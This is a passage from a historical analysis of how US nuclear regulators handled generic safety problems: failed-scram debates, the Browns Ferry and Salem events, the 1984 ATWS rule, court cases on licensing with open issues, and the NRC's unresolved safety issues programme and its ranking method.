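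EPRI estimated that the naval record included about 75,000 successful scrams, but the data were classified, so outsiders couldn't check them. The staff examined the naval systems, thought EPRI had misread the record, and left it out. They said including it wouldn't change their conclusion.

The two sides also disagreed about what counted as a test. EPRI proposed counting up to 200 tests per year of the electrical equipment at a BWR. In a reply in the ACRS records, the staff objected that testing one channel doesn't test the whole system against a shared failure. They counted one full test per month.

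EPRI had a reasonable objection of its own. *Anticipated transients without scram*, an article in the journal *Nuclear Safety* about EPRI's work, points out that the models predicted significantly more failures than had occurred. But the record was far too short to settle the matter. By the staff's calculation, it would take 58,000 reactor-years without a failure to demonstrate a rate of one in a million, even with only 50 percent confidence:

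58,000 years × 12 tests = 696,000 tests

A system that fails once in a million times has about an even chance of passing that many tests in a row. The roughly 150 nuclear power plants then operating worldwide would have needed almost 400 years to collect the data, or more than 1,600 years for 95 percent confidence.

The staff wanted no more than one unacceptable accident of this kind per million reactor-years. They expected about six upsets per year that could be serious without a scram, so the scram system could fail only about once in six million demands. Even by EPRI's figures, reactors missed this goal. EPRI expected three such upsets per year and three scram failures per million demands, which makes nine accidents per million reactor-years. The two sides were therefore also arguing about how much risk was acceptable, which better data on scrams couldn't have settled.

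The staff eventually gave up the numerical goal. Hanauer (1979), by then at the NRC, explained why in *Anticipated Transients Without Scram: Will It Ever End?* A review group had found that the Reactor Safety Study, the main government estimate of accident risks, greatly understated its own uncertainty. The staff would now choose changes by engineering judgment. They thought the current risk was acceptably small but might not stay so. The Three Mile Island accident interrupted industry's work on the supporting analysis, and the staff expected further delay for pressurized water reactors.

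### Browns Ferry 3

On 28 June 1980, operators at Browns Ferry 3, a BWR in Alabama, were shutting the reactor down to repair the feedwater system. After reducing power to about 35 percent, they pressed the scram buttons as the next routine step (Lanik, 1981, *Browns Ferry Unit 3 Partial Failure to Scram Event*). Of the 185 control rods, 76 didn't go in fully, all of them on the east side of the core (NRC, 1980, *Failure of 76 of 185 Control Rods to Fully Insert*).

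The operators saw that the rods were still out and tried again. After the second attempt, 59 rods remained partly withdrawn, and after the third, 47. The fourth attempt inserted them all, about 14 minutes after the first.

Water pressure drives the rods in a BWR. Each rod has its own piston, and during a scram the water on the far side of the piston has to drain into a large pipe called the scram discharge volume. If that pipe is already full, the water cannot drain and the rod stops. At Browns Ferry, half the rods drained into the same volume. The NRC was nearly certain that water had collected there, probably because of a blockage in the vent or drain, but nobody ever found one.

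The manufacturers had defended the mechanical parts of their scram systems with particular vigour, and said that any shared failure would be electrical. The NRC staff, too, had seen no failure of the rods or their drives that came close to preventing a scram. Lochbaum notes in *Fission Stories #107* that the Reactor Safety Study had put the chance of blocked discharge piping interfering with a shutdown at less than one in ten million. The Browns Ferry failure came after so few reactor-years that it was strong evidence that this estimate was too low.

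The failure did no damage because the reactor was at low power and nothing else had gone wrong. The NRC's *BWR Scram Discharge Volume Systems* cites a 12 June bulletin on deterioration of these volumes, issued sixteen days before the failure, so the agency already knew something about the weakness.

### Salem

Salem 1, a Westinghouse PWR in New Jersey, failed in a different way. Electromagnets hold the rods above the core, and opening either of two circuit breakers cuts the current and lets the rods fall. On 25 February 1983, during startup, low water in a steam generator triggered a scram signal. The signal reached both breakers, but neither opened. The operators shut the reactor down by hand about 25 seconds later.

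The next day, NRC inspectors discovered that the automatic scram had also failed on 22 February. The operators had shut the reactor down by hand then too, but nobody had noticed the failure, and the plant had restarted with the same breakers.

Investigators blamed poor maintenance. Lubricant had turned into something like glue, and workers had swapped parts between breakers even though the parts didn't quite fit. The second breaker gave little protection because the same people had maintained both in the same way. As at Browns Ferry, the reactor was at low power. The operators also happened to be standing at the right control panel.

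### The rule of 1984

The NRC published its rule, 10 CFR 50.62, on 26 June 1984. It set different requirements for each type of reactor:

| Reactor maker | Required equipment |
|---|---|
| Westinghouse (PWR) | Separate equipment to start the backup feedwater and stop the turbine |
| Combustion Engineering, Babcock and Wilcox (PWR) | The same, plus a second scram system |
| General Electric (BWR) | A second system to trigger rod insertion, automatic shut-off of the circulation pumps, and a minimum flow and strength of borated water |

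Stopping the turbine saves water in the steam generators and delays the rise in pressure. Federal regulations, as published online in the eCFR, require the PWR equipment to differ from the normal scram system all the way from "sensor output to final actuation device", so a fault like the one in the Kahl relays should not disable both.

Combustion Engineering and Babcock and Wilcox plants needed a second scram system because their relief valves could release less pressure. The staff also expected that, for up to half of each fuel cycle, hotter coolant wouldn't slow fission enough to protect these plants.

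After Salem, the staff wanted Westinghouse plants to have a second scram system as well, but the NRC lists no such requirement for them in its later account of the rule. Instead, the plants most like Salem had to improve their breakers and maintenance under separate NRC instructions.

### What moved the decision

The staff had done much of the analysis before either failure. They had taken a position in 1973 and in 1978 had proposed equipment to limit the consequences. In February 1980, four months before Browns Ferry, the NRC issued the order that led the owners of every operating BWR to install the automatic pump shut-off. But after seven years of argument there was still no general rule.

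Representative Udall inquired about Browns Ferry, and that September the staff sent the commissioners a proposed rule. In November 1981 the NRC asked for comments on that version, on one by Commissioner Joseph Hendrie, and on one by a group of utilities. Of the 40 comments it received, 19 favoured no rule and only one, from a private citizen in Mentor, Ohio, supported the staff's version.

The NRC set up a task force in July 1982 to finish the rule, so it might have issued one without the Salem failures. But Minogue (1983), who directed the NRC's research office, wrote in *Amendments to 10 CFR 50 Related to Anticipated Transients Without Scram* that the failures had "significantly increased interest" in the problem and made the staff hurry. He had no obvious reason to exaggerate their effect.

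The failures had less influence on what the rule contained. Most of the rule came from the utilities' proposal, and the staff compared the cost of each change with the risk it would remove. A larger, automatic boron system for existing BWRs would have cut the risk about sevenfold, but the staff rejected it because it would cost about $24 million per plant, compared with $3.5 million to $5.5 million for the changes they recommended. They also considered leaving the matter to individual plants, but thought a rule would be more efficient, partly because objectors kept raising the problem in separate cases.

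Salem also changed the analysis. Afterwards the staff estimated that Westinghouse scram systems, before any repairs, failed about 200 times per million demands, which was close to their 1978 estimate and more than 60 times EPRI's. The events seem to be why the rule was issued, though its contents came mostly from the analysis.

Lochbaum argues that the rule came too late to matter. After each failure the NRC had sent bulletins requiring owners to fix the specific weakness, and he thinks these fixes improved scram systems more than the rule did. He has a good case for Browns Ferry, because the second system for BWRs adds new circuits that act on the same pistons, so it wouldn't have removed the water that blocked the rods.

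The NRC reviewed the rule in 2003 and judged it effective. It also found that automatic scrams had fallen from about four per reactor-year in 1983 to 0.5 since 1997, which by itself made the accident about eight times less likely. The commissioners had urged utilities to reduce scrams when they issued the rule, but hadn't required it, and Lochbaum attributes the decline to ordinary experience. This supports his view that much of the improvement came from something other than the rule. It is weak evidence about the value of the extra equipment, which is there in case of a shared fault that nobody has found yet. The NRC had recorded no complete scram failure since 1984, so the equipment hadn't been tested in one.

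## Whether a plant could be licensed while a shared problem stayed open

The AEC and the NRC argued about failed scrams from 1973 to 1984 and kept licensing reactors in the meantime. Opponents of those reactors asked whether the law allowed the agency to license another plant while a danger common to every plant was unresolved.

Whether an open safety question blocked a plant depended on which licence the utility wanted. *Unresolved Safety Issues in Nuclear Power Plant Licensing* (1980), a note in the *Columbia Journal of Environmental Law*, explains that the agency could issue a construction permit with safety questions still open if it had "reasonable assurance" that they would be settled before the plant was finished. For an operating licence, it needed reasonable assurance that the plant could run without endangering the public. In 1961, in a suit over the fast breeder reactor on Lake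 Erie, the Supreme Court let the AEC permit construction before reaching a final conclusion on safety, because a construction permit didn't guarantee an operating licence.

This works well when the utility can do the missing work itself. It can finish designing its pumps while it pours the concrete, but it can't find out alone how irradiated steel breaks or make the staff decide what to require about failed scrams. The answer to a shared problem may come from a national research programme that doesn't follow any one plant's construction schedule.

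### Midland's "other problems"

The courts considered this question in a case about Midland, Michigan, where Consumers Power applied in January 1969 to build two pressurized water reactors that would supply steam as well as electricity. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards finished its review in June 1970. In its *Report on Midland Plant Units 1 & 2* (1970), the committee named specific problems and recommended solutions. It also included a version of its stock paragraph about "other problems" cited in earlier reports, and asked that their solutions "apply equally" to Midland. The committee believed that all these items could be resolved during construction.

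Two groups opposed the permits. One, called Saginaw, included environmental groups and the United Automobile Workers. The other consisted of Nelson Aeschliman and five other people who lived near the site. Saginaw sent the committee more than 300 written questions, asked for its documents and tried to question its chairman under oath. The licensing board refused to allow any of this. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Vermont Yankee Nuclear Power Corp. v. NRDC* (1978) gives the history of the case.

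The board decided to grant the permits on 14 December 1972, according to *Affidavit of Myron M. Cherry in Support of Motion to Recall*, by Saginaw's lawyer. The committee sent the AEC its first list of shared problems four days later, so the objectors had gone through the hearings without it.

### Two courts read the letter

On 21 July 1976 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled against the permits. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary of *Aeschliman v. NRC* (1976), the main reason was that the agency had failed to consider energy conservation as an alternative to the plant. Chief Judge Bazelon, who wrote the opinion, also found the committee's letter inadequate.

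According to the U.S. Supreme Court's later summary, the appeals court reasoned that one purpose of the letter was to inform "all concerned" of a plant's possible hazards. The letter therefore had to be understandable to a layman and had to say which earlier reports described the "other problems". The appeals court concluded that the licensing board should have sent the letter back for an explanation, even though nobody had asked it to. The court agreed with the board, however, that questioning individual committee members was the wrong way to get one.

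The agency complied while the case went on. In September the NRC asked for the letter to go back to the committee. On 14 October the licensing board returned the 1970 letter and a supplement from that September to the ACRS chairman, Dade Moeller, and asked what the committee planned to do.

The Supreme Court reversed the appeals court on 3 April 1978. Justice William Rehnquist wrote for all seven justices who took part. He agreed that publishing the committee's letters served an important function, but concluded from the law's history that their main function was to give the agency expert technical advice. The public was entitled to know the committee's position on the plant and the reasons for it, but the committee didn't have to explain every shared problem in every letter.

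Rehnquist also saw no concealment, since the earlier reports were in the agency's public documents room and the committee had since produced its list. Nobody had asked the board to send the letter back, and the law did not allow a court to order it. He thought cancelling a construction permit after seven years over one reference to "other problems" bordered on "the Kafkaesque".

Rehnquist was right that cancelling the permits was a severe remedy for an unclear paragraph, especially when the plant still needed an operating licence. His view of the letter's readers is less convincing. Congress had made the committee's reports public in 1957 because the AEC had kept one secret, so informing the public was a large part of the law's purpose. Even if the letter was mainly for the agency, the licensing board had to decide whether Midland was safe enough to build, and the letter gave it little information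 because it didn't name the problems. The committee members and the staff presumably knew which problems the paragraph meant, but the board's members did not.

The argument about the public documents room has a similar weakness. The old reports were available, but the committee didn't identify the relevant ones in the Midland letter. The list of December 1972 shows that the committee wasn't hiding anything, but also that it could easily have been clearer, because it fitted 47 problems and a covering letter into seven pages. Nobody asked the board to return the letter, but Saginaw had tried to get answers from the committee directly. It is unclear from the opinion how many of Saginaw's 300 questions concerned the "other problems".

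The Supreme Court ruled that courts couldn't make the committee explain itself, which left the NRC to decide what to require. The Court didn't decide how much doubt about a shared problem was too much.

### River Bend and North Anna

By then the NRC's judges had started to answer it. Appeal boards heard the last appeal a party could make by right within the agency, although, according to the NRC, the commissioners could choose to review a case after that. A 1977 appeal board decision about River Bend, a plant that Gulf States Utilities planned to build, set out how the staff should deal with shared problems that were still open.

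According to *Unresolved Safety Issues in Nuclear Power Plant Licensing*, the appeal board required the staff's safety evaluation to describe each significant problem, along with its solution or the staff's plan for finding one, and to give the public enough information to understand the implications. The appeals court had wanted much the same from the committee, but the duty now fell on the staff, who had the time and the engineers to carry it out.

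The decision was less helpful to people who wanted to contest a licence. The appeal board presumed that the staff's judgment was reasonable. To raise a shared problem, an objector had to show that it had some special connection to the plant, beyond its importance for plants in general. Because shared problems affect many plants in the same way, an objector could be right about a danger at River Bend and still fail because other plants faced the same danger.

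The reason for the requirement was sensible. One general hearing can replace many repetitive ones, as it had for emergency cooling. But that argument is strong only if a general hearing takes place, and for most shared problems there was only a staff programme, where nobody could question the staff's witnesses.

Even when nobody objected, hearing boards had to consider whether the staff's review had been adequate. In 1978 an appeal board applied this requirement to the North Anna plant in Virginia. According to the note, it looked for "an apparent basis" for the staff's decision to let the plant operate, and asked whether the staff had dealt with the shared problems in a way that was "at least plausible". An appeal board could raise a serious safety matter on its own, but only "sparingly and only in extraordinary circumstances".

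Checking that a reason is plausible is a much weaker test than checking that it is correct. A small board couldn't repeat years of research on vessel steel or scram systems, so it had to rely on the staff to some extent. But it could have asked what evidence the staff had for expecting a solution, and how long similar problems had taken to solve. Checking that a reason existed helped keep the staff from forgetting a problem, but did little to catch their mistakes about it.

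### Seven reasons to go ahead

The Tennessee Valley Authority's application for two reactors at Yellow Creek shows what kinds of reason the staff could give. In its 1978 decision, the board listed seven:

- Engineers had solved the problem for this reactor.
- The staff could reasonably expect a solution before the plant started operating.
- The problem wouldn't affect safety until the plant had run for years, and other ways of avoiding undue risk would exist by then.
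- The staff believed current standards were adequate but wanted studies to confirm it.
- The event was too unlikely to be credible.
- The work was meant to clear up confusing, conflicting or impractical regulations.
- Existing criteria were adequate but could be better.

Only a solution for the particular reactor is something an inspector could examine. The other reasons are mostly predictions, or judgments that the current rules are good enough, though some are still good reasons. For example, a vessel takes years to become brittle, so a new plant can safely start up before anyone has settled the limit for old ones, as long as someone does settle it.

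The board added that it "has not independently evaluated" the staff's descriptions, its plans or its reasons for licensing. It also let the staff decide which problems needed a full explanation. The River Bend decision required one only for problems with "potentially significant public safety implications", and the staff said that most shared problems had no such implications. The board accepted this answer, though it admitted that a board would normally decide that itself from the evidence.

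Failed scrams did count as significant, and the board noticed that the staff hadn't properly described them. Because nobody was contesting the application, the board took a definition from the AEC staff's 1973 report and considered the requirement met. The decision was supposed to inform the public about the problem, but it relied on this five-year-old description. *Unresolved Safety Issues in Nuclear Power Plant Licensing* points out that the staff had published a new study that April, which cast doubt on whether scram systems were reliable enough.

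The staff had told the board that it could reasonably expect a solution before Yellow Creek operated. The committee's lists roughly indicate how reliable such predictions were likely to be. The committee fully resolved only 12 of its original 22 pending problems in about six years, roughly the time Oyster Creek took from order to operation. The staff may have been able to tell the easy problems from the hard ones, but a board with these figures should have asked how the staff did so.

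Considering the problems one at a time created another difficulty. Suppose, as an invented example, that a plant has 20 open problems, and that each has one chance in 100,000 per year of causing a serious accident. A reviewer might accept any one of them. If they are unrelated, the total yearly chance is about:

20 × 0.00001 = 0.0002

This is one in 5,000. The note makes a similar objection without the numbers: how could the NRC know that the risk added by an open problem was acceptable if nobody had measured the risk of the whole plant? The NRC had a partial excuse, because its main attempt to measure that risk, the Reactor Safety Study, had just lost much of its credibility. But that was a reason to be more careful about adding up judgments that each seemed plausible.

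### Three Mile Island and the word "generic"

Critics suspected that the staff called problems generic to postpone solving them. The question in the note's subtitle is whether the public was getting reasonable assurance of safety or a "Nuclear Shell Game". At a plant's hearing, the staff could say that a general programme was dealing with the problem. That programme had no fixed end date, and meanwhile construction continued, which made it harder to refuse the plant an operating licence.

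The best-known example comes from a 1979 report on how the NRC had licensed Three Mile Island 2, written by the legal staff of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island. According to the note's account of that report, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards had recommended further study of the causes and likely course of various accidents before Three Mile Island 2 began commercial operation. The NRC staff removed the matter from the licence review by defining it as generic.

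The example is serious because the operators misread the state of the reactor during the accident and cut back the emergency cooling. A relief valve had stuck open, and they didn't realise it for more than two hours. A study of how accidents develop might have prepared them, although nobody can know whether it would have covered this kind of accident or whether its findings would have reached them in time. The case is good evidence that the label could remove a useful request from a plant's review, but weaker evidence that it caused the accident.

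Two other warnings were missed for the opposite reason. In 1977 a consultant to the committee suggested that a small loss-of-coolant accident might differ from a large one in kind, not just in severity. His report never reached the NRC because it wasn't thought to identify a generic problem. That September a relief valve malfunctioned at the Davis-Besse plant, in an event similar to the later one at Three Mile Island. Similar failures had happened at several plants, but the NRC had listed them only as "Valve Malfunctions". These problems might have received more attention if someone had called them generic.

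Calling a problem generic therefore did less harm than failing to act on it afterward. The label was useful for emergency cooling, where it led to a hearing and a rule, but for failed scrams it led to eleven years of argument. The critics are right about failed scrams, though the emergency cooling case shows that delay wasn't inevitable.

### What a halt would have cost

Defenders of the NRC's practice usually argue that stopping every plant for every open question would be disproportionate, and the committee's list supports them. Each of its seven reports had at least 22 pending items, so a rule against licensing with any of them open would have stopped all new reactors from December 1972 until at least March 1979. Some of those items, such as the earthquake scram, might never have needed any action.

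Courts were also reluctant to shut down plants that were already running. When the appeals court refused in 1975 to close 20 plants over emergency cooling, it asked only whether the AEC's findings were reasonable. According to the Environmental Law Reporter, the court considered this the right test for a request for interim relief. It was not a demanding test, but the AEC had at least required those plants to meet temporary limits while it wrote the final rule.

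Those limits show that the agency had more choices than licensing a plant or halting it. A plant that couldn't meet the interim criteria at full power could still run at lower power. The utilities then produced less electricity, but the public got some protection immediately and the utilities had a reason to want the problem solved. They had no such reason when the agency granted an operating licence on the prediction that a solution would come.

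The NRC also paused licensing over a shared question at least once. The appeals court struck down the AEC's general rule on the environmental effects of nuclear waste and fuel reprocessing on the same day it ruled on Midland. In response, the NRC processed applications only "up to the point of licensing" while the staff prepared a new analysis. It expected the pause to last several weeks. It adopted an interim rule in 1977, applied it to the Vermont Yankee plant, and found that the benefits still outweighed the costs.

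The NRC stopped issuing licences because a court had removed their legal basis, which the NRC could restore with a new analysis. By contrast, fixing the problem of failed scrams required new equipment and a decision about who would pay for it, so a pause might have lasted years. An open-ended pause may not have been possible, but the NRC did stop issuing licences for a short time, while it completed a definite task, without stopping its reviews or the construction of plants that already had permits.

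Waiting also made any later halt more expensive. In a 1979 case about another plant, objectors argued that the money already spent on a finished reactor would push the NRC toward approving it. The appeals court recognised that this might sometimes happen, but refused to presume that officials would neglect their duty. Past spending didn't always prevent a shutdown recommendation, since the NRC's staff recommended closing Yankee Rowe in 1991, after thirty years of operation. But that recommendation affected one small plant, while a similar one about failed scrams would have affected every reactor whose owner had relied on the staff's promise of a solution.

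## The programme Congress required in 1977

When the NRC staff told a licensing board to expect a solution to a shared problem, they were relying on work outside the case. On 8 October 1976 the NRC's commissioners ordered the staff to write a plan for that work, with a schedule, a priority and a staffing estimate for each task. In December 1977 Congress made a plan a legal requirement by adding section 210 to the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974, the law that had created the NRC.

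Section 210 required the NRC to develop a plan for specifying and analysing "unresolved safety issues" and to take whatever action was necessary "to implement corrective measures". The NRC had to send Congress the plan by 1 January 1978 and then report on its progress every year. *Appendix G*, the NRC's history of the programme, reprints the section.

Congress was therefore asking for changes at the plants as well as policy decisions, which was more than the committee required to call an issue "resolved". But section 210 set deadlines only for reports, not for solving an issue or installing the solution.

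The first report to Congress, NUREG-0410, covered much more than the law required. The preface mentions environmental questions, improvements to licensing, and rules that might be stricter than necessary (NRC, 1978). The staff sorted all this work into the four categories, A to D, that the committee had recently borrowed for its own list. The NRC's *Task Action Plan Items* shows that the staff's 1978 lists had 41 tasks in Category A, 73 in B, 17 in C and three in D. Category B included both the reliability of emergency diesel generators and the value of aerial photographs for evaluating sites. Major notes that the staff wrote task descriptions and schedules only for Category A.

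### The original 17 issues

Section 210 doesn't define an unresolved safety issue. The staff used a definition with four conditions, which the NRC traces to a report of January 1979:

- **The matter affects a number of plants.** A fault at a single plant didn't count, however serious it was.
- **It raises important questions about whether existing safety requirements are adequate.** The doubt had to be about the rules themselves. A utility that broke a sound rule was a matter for inspectors.
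- **Nobody has yet developed a final resolution.** An issue could leave the list once the NRC had an answer, even if no plant had installed anything.
- **It involves conditions "not likely to be acceptable over the lifetime of the plants affected".** The NRC could tolerate the condition for now, but probably not for the 40 years of a licence.

Under the last condition, the NRC could tell Congress that a problem was serious and still let plants run. This was hard to defend for failed scrams, because one could happen in a plant's first year.

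The staff chose 17 issues, which covered 22 of their Category A tasks. The table shows which ones they considered resolved when Major wrote his memo in July 1980.

| Issue | Staff tasks | Date of the staff's resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Water hammer (violent surges of water in pipes) | A-1 | – |
| Uneven forces on a PWR's cooling system after a pipe break | A-2 | – |
| Damage to steam generator tubes | A-3 to A-5 | – |
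| Forces on General Electric's Mark I and Mark II containments | A-6 to A-8, A-39 | A-6 only, December 1977 |
| Failed scrams | A-9 | – |
| Cracks in BWR feedwater nozzles | A-10 | – |
| Toughness of reactor vessel steel | A-11 | – |
| Toughness of supports for steam generators and coolant pumps | A-12 | October 1979 |
| Failures that spread from one system to another | A-17 | – |
| Electrical equipment that must work during an accident | A-24 | December 1979 |
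| Surges of pressure in PWR vessels | A-26 | September 1978 |
| Removing heat after shutdown | A-31 | May 1978 |
| Heavy loads moving near spent fuel | A-36 | – |
| Earthquake design | A-40 | – |
| Cracks in BWR pipes | A-42 | October 1979 |
| Emergency sumps in the containment | A-43 | – |
| Loss of all alternating current | A-44 | – |

The staff resolved five issues and part of a sixth in under three years, but each resolution was a document, such as a guide or a technical report. The NRC later added five more issues, including pressurized thermal shock.

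### Ranking everything else

The Three Mile Island accident drew staff away from all work except these issues. It also raised many new ones, so the NRC needed a better way to decide which problems its remaining engineers should work on.

By then the staff had sorted the issues four ways. They used the letter categories in 1977, eight groups by type in early 1978, and four levels of risk later that year. In early 1979 they began awarding points for factors such as safety, deadline pressure and effects on licensing. After the accident they decided the points were too subjective, and in December 1983 the commissioners approved a method that compared risk with cost. The staff published the results in NUREG-0933, the NRC's catalogue of shared issues. They didn't rank the unresolved safety issues, which already had high priority, or dangers that might need an immediate order.

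The method measures harm in person-rem, the total radiation dose to a population. A thousand people who each receive one rem have a combined dose of 1,000 person-rem. The staff calculated what it would cost to prevent each person-rem:

R = C / (N × F × T × D)

Here C is the total cost to the NRC and industry, N is the number of reactors affected, and T is their average remaining life in years. F is how much the solution would reduce the yearly chance of an accident at each reactor, and D is the public dose from one accident. A low R means the solution is good value.

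The rank depended on R and on how much the solution would reduce the chance of core damage. In September 1995, the dividing line for R doubled to $2,000 per person-rem.

| Reduction in core damage per reactor-year | R below $2,000 | R above $2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1 in 10,000 | High | High |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | High | Medium |
| 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | Medium | Low |
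| 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million | Low | Drop |
| Less than 1 in 10 million | Drop | Drop |

The NRC's written criteria also give one in 100,000 as the limit for an automatic high rank, probably a leftover from before the agency raised its thresholds in the 1990s.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a fault affects 20 PWRs with an average of 25 years left. Fixing it would reduce the chance of a core melt by two in 100,000 per reactor-year. For D, take 1,000,000 person-rem, the NRC's figure for one of its less severe kinds of core melt. The fix would then prevent an expected dose of:

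20 × 0.00002 × 25 × 1,000,000 = 10,000 person-rem

If the total cost is $15 million, R is $1,500 and the issue ranks high. If each plant must also stay shut for two extra days, the total cost rises by $12 million, because the staff valued a lost day at $300,000. That raises R to $2,700 and lowers the rank to medium.

The staff could also subtract from a solution's cost the damage it would prevent, up to about $2 billion for the loss of a plant. The 20 plants together have one chance in 100 of the accident over their remaining lives, so the saving is $20 million before any discount for future years. The net cost falls to $7 million, R falls to $700, and the issue ranks high again. An issue's rank could depend as much on what the staff chose to count as on the engineering.

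Delay could also lower an issue's rank. If nobody fixes the issue in the original example for ten years, each plant has only 15 years left. The same fix then prevents 6,000 person-rem, R rises from $1,500 to $2,500, and the issue drops to medium. The fix may also cost more, because a change that is cheap at the design stage can be very expensive in a finished plant. The NRC's procedures required the staff to consider this, but the formula itself made an old, neglected problem look less worth solving.

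The dose figures were also rough. They were based on the assumptions that 340 people per square mile lived within 50 miles of every plant and that nobody evacuated. These assumptions were good enough for comparing issues, but they understated the harm from an accident near a large city. The staff called the figures an aid to judgment and generally chose the higher rank when in serious doubt.

They also warned against adding the estimates together. Two issues could involve the same accident, so the sum would probably exceed the plants' total risk. For issues about human error, it might be twice the true figure. The staff could therefore rank the issues roughly, but they couldn't use the estimates to work out the combined risk of all the open issues.

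The committee reviewed the rankings. *Proposed Priority Rankings of Generic Issues* (Ward, 1992) covers a group of 28 issues. The staff wanted to drop 15, 11 of them because another issue or programme covered the same concern. The committee put off one decision because the staff's evaluation was "poorly written".

The committee also objected to how the staff had classified computer-based protection systems. The staff had once put this subject in their top category but now treated it as a licensing matter, saying that digital technology wouldn't change the safety of current plants. The committee replied that the staff, the committee and industry were all working hard to learn how the technology affected safety. It asked for written answers to its comments, but the staff still assigned the ranks.

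### From an answer to a built plant

Between 1983 and 1999 the NRC processed about 836 issues. A staff member, the committee or someone outside the agency could propose one. The staff first set aside proposals that were mainly about the environment or licensing. They then ranked the safety issues, using estimates from Pacific Northwest Laboratory for many of them, and other NRC engineers checked each ranking. The NRC normally stopped work on an issue if it ranked the issue low or decided to drop it.

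If the issue was not dropped, the staff wrote an action plan that named the people responsible and set dates. They looked for a solution in operating experience, tests and calculations, and compared the costs and benefits of the practical options. The proposal then went for review, as appropriate, to an internal committee on new requirements, to the ACRS, to the NRC's executive director and to the commissioners.

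A proposal to change existing plants also had to meet the backfit rule, 10 CFR 50.109. If the staff found that plants needed the change to give the public adequate protection, the NRC required it regardless of cost. If the change would only make adequately safe plants safer, the staff had to analyse nine factors listed in the rule. Under the NRC's later procedures, the NRC could drop an issue at this point if the improvement wasn't substantial or didn't justify the cost.

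There is a good argument for this rule. A utility builds a plant to standards that the NRC has approved, and money spent on a trivial change isn't available for a more useful one. But the rule also makes it harder to require changes at plants that are already built, because changing them costs more. If the NRC takes ten years to settle a problem, a change it could easily have justified at the start may no longer be worth the money.

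As a result, a general answer may apply only to future plants. The NRC lists water hammer among the issues that led to a new rule or guidance, but the Project on Government Oversight points out that the NRC resolved the issue in 1984 without requiring corrections at operating plants. The requirements are stricter for new designs, for which an applicant must propose a solution to every relevant unresolved safety issue and every relevant issue ranked medium or high.

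The rule depends heavily on what "adequate protection" means. *Efforts to Ensure Nuclear Power Plant Safety Can Be Strengthened* (1987), by Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO), reports that the NRC's commissioners couldn't agree on a closely related question, how serious a plant's problems had to be before the NRC would close it. The NRC had shut down five operating plants in 25 years and left others with similar problems running. Its research director said such decisions had to be made case by case. That may be true of the final decision, but without a standard, neither utilities nor the public could predict it.

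Once the NRC had decided on a change, each utility committed to a schedule. The utility was normally supposed to finish the work within two refuelling shutdowns, and within three years at most. After finishing, it had 30 days to certify this in writing, and NRC staff could inspect the result.

Issue A-46, about whether equipment in operating plants would survive an earthquake, took much longer. The NRC identified it as an unresolved safety issue in March 1981. Almost 17 years later, the NRC's records listed 58 plants that hadn't made the required changes and 65 where the agency hadn't verified them, according to *Management of Safety Issues* (Collins, 1998).

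### How well the programme worked

The NRC resolved issues faster after Three Mile Island, but it identified new ones even faster. GAO's *Management Weaknesses Affect Nuclear Regulatory Commission Efforts To Address Safety Issues* (1984) reported that the backlog was larger than before the accident. In December 1986 the backlog stood at 163 issues, 32 of which the NRC considered a significant risk. The NRC had identified 41 issues and resolved 32 in fiscal years 1985 and 1986. At that rate of 16 resolved a year, clearing the backlog would have taken about a decade even if nobody had found another issue. Resolving a single issue could take from a few months to more than ten years.

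GAO also wanted the NRC to track each solution until every affected plant had installed it. The NRC agreed and decided to make utilities confirm when they had finished. GAO suggested that Congress require yearly totals of the issues identified, resolved and fixed, but Congress didn't act. Such totals would have shown whether the NRC was meeting the part of section 210 that called for corrective measures.

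The Project on Government Oversight attempted a similar count in its 1996 report. The group was a critic of the NRC but took its figures from the agency's own records. It found 76 high-priority improvements that utilities hadn't made, across at least 62 plants. Utilities said they had made another 389, but the NRC hadn't verified them. The group also found that the NRC had closed 33 of 62 high-priority issues since 1984 without requiring anything, and it saw these closures as a way of dismissing problems.

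The 33 closed issues are weak evidence of that. A high rank was a deliberately cautious first estimate, so some issues were bound to look less serious after a proper study. The NRC drew the opposite conclusion from similar results. It decided its rankings had allowed too much for uncertainty, and raised the thresholds so that fewer such issues would rank high. Neither side could tell from the totals alone whether the NRC had been right to close a particular issue.

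The figures for unfinished work are stronger evidence, though they also have problems. In December 1997 the group wrote to the NRC about Washington Nuclear 2, where the agency's database still listed the emergency power issue as unverified. According to a newspaper article enclosed with the letter, the plant had installed three emergency generators before it began operating. An NRC spokesman admitted that updating the entry had been on the agency's to-do list "for a while". The error undermined the group's warning about that plant but supported its complaint about the NRC, because the agency couldn't rely on its own database to show which plants it had checked.

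Collins, who directed the NRC's reactor office, answered that letter in January 1998. He reported that the backlog had shrunk since March 1996, especially for verification. Seven unresolved safety issues still had open entries, but apart from those for A-46, most were for one site, Browns Ferry. Nine of the lower class of generic safety issues still needed work, at a total of 13 plants.

This was a reasonable answer to the claim that shared problems were going unfixed everywhere, although Collins warned that nobody had done an overall quality check on the open entries. It was less convincing about the delays. The group had asked for time limits, with penalties for utilities that missed them. Collins replied that plants differed, so the NRC generally asked each utility to propose its own schedule. He said the NRC could penalise a utility that broke its requirements, but he didn't explain why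 A-46 was still unfinished at 58 plants.

### From ranking to screening

In June 1999 the NRC replaced the four ranks with a screening process. A panel first decided whether an issue might involve adequate protection, a substantial improvement in safety, or a rule that burdened utilities unnecessarily. Issues that passed went through technical assessment, writing and issuing any new requirements, installation, verification and closure. The NRC could close an issue only after its staff judged the changes adequate at every affected plant, though they didn't always have to inspect each one.

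This came closer to what Congress had asked for in 1977 than the committee's old meaning of "resolved". But that December, a general law ended many reporting requirements, including the one for these yearly reports to Congress. The NRC's *Generic Issues Program* still describes the programme as a duty under section 210 and says the agency reports its progress to Congress and the public.

In 2007 the NRC narrowed the programme. It planned to end the programme's work on an issue once it had identified the rule or guidance needed, and to leave installation and verification to other NRC programmes. It also confirmed that it would exclude issues that needed long studies or experiments to determine their risk. The NRC's *Resolution of Generic Safety Issues* lists seven conditions for a generic issue, including that it is well defined, that the staff can adequately determine its risk, and that no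 other programme can readily deal with it.

These conditions help prevent issues from staying open for decades, but they would probably have excluded some of the most important problems in the committee's early letters. In 1965 nobody could say how likely a large reactor vessel was to break, and in 1971 nobody could measure the safety margin of emergency cooling. Both questions needed years of experiments. The NRC can send such questions to its research programme instead, but they then lose the schedule and public tracking that a generic issue receives.

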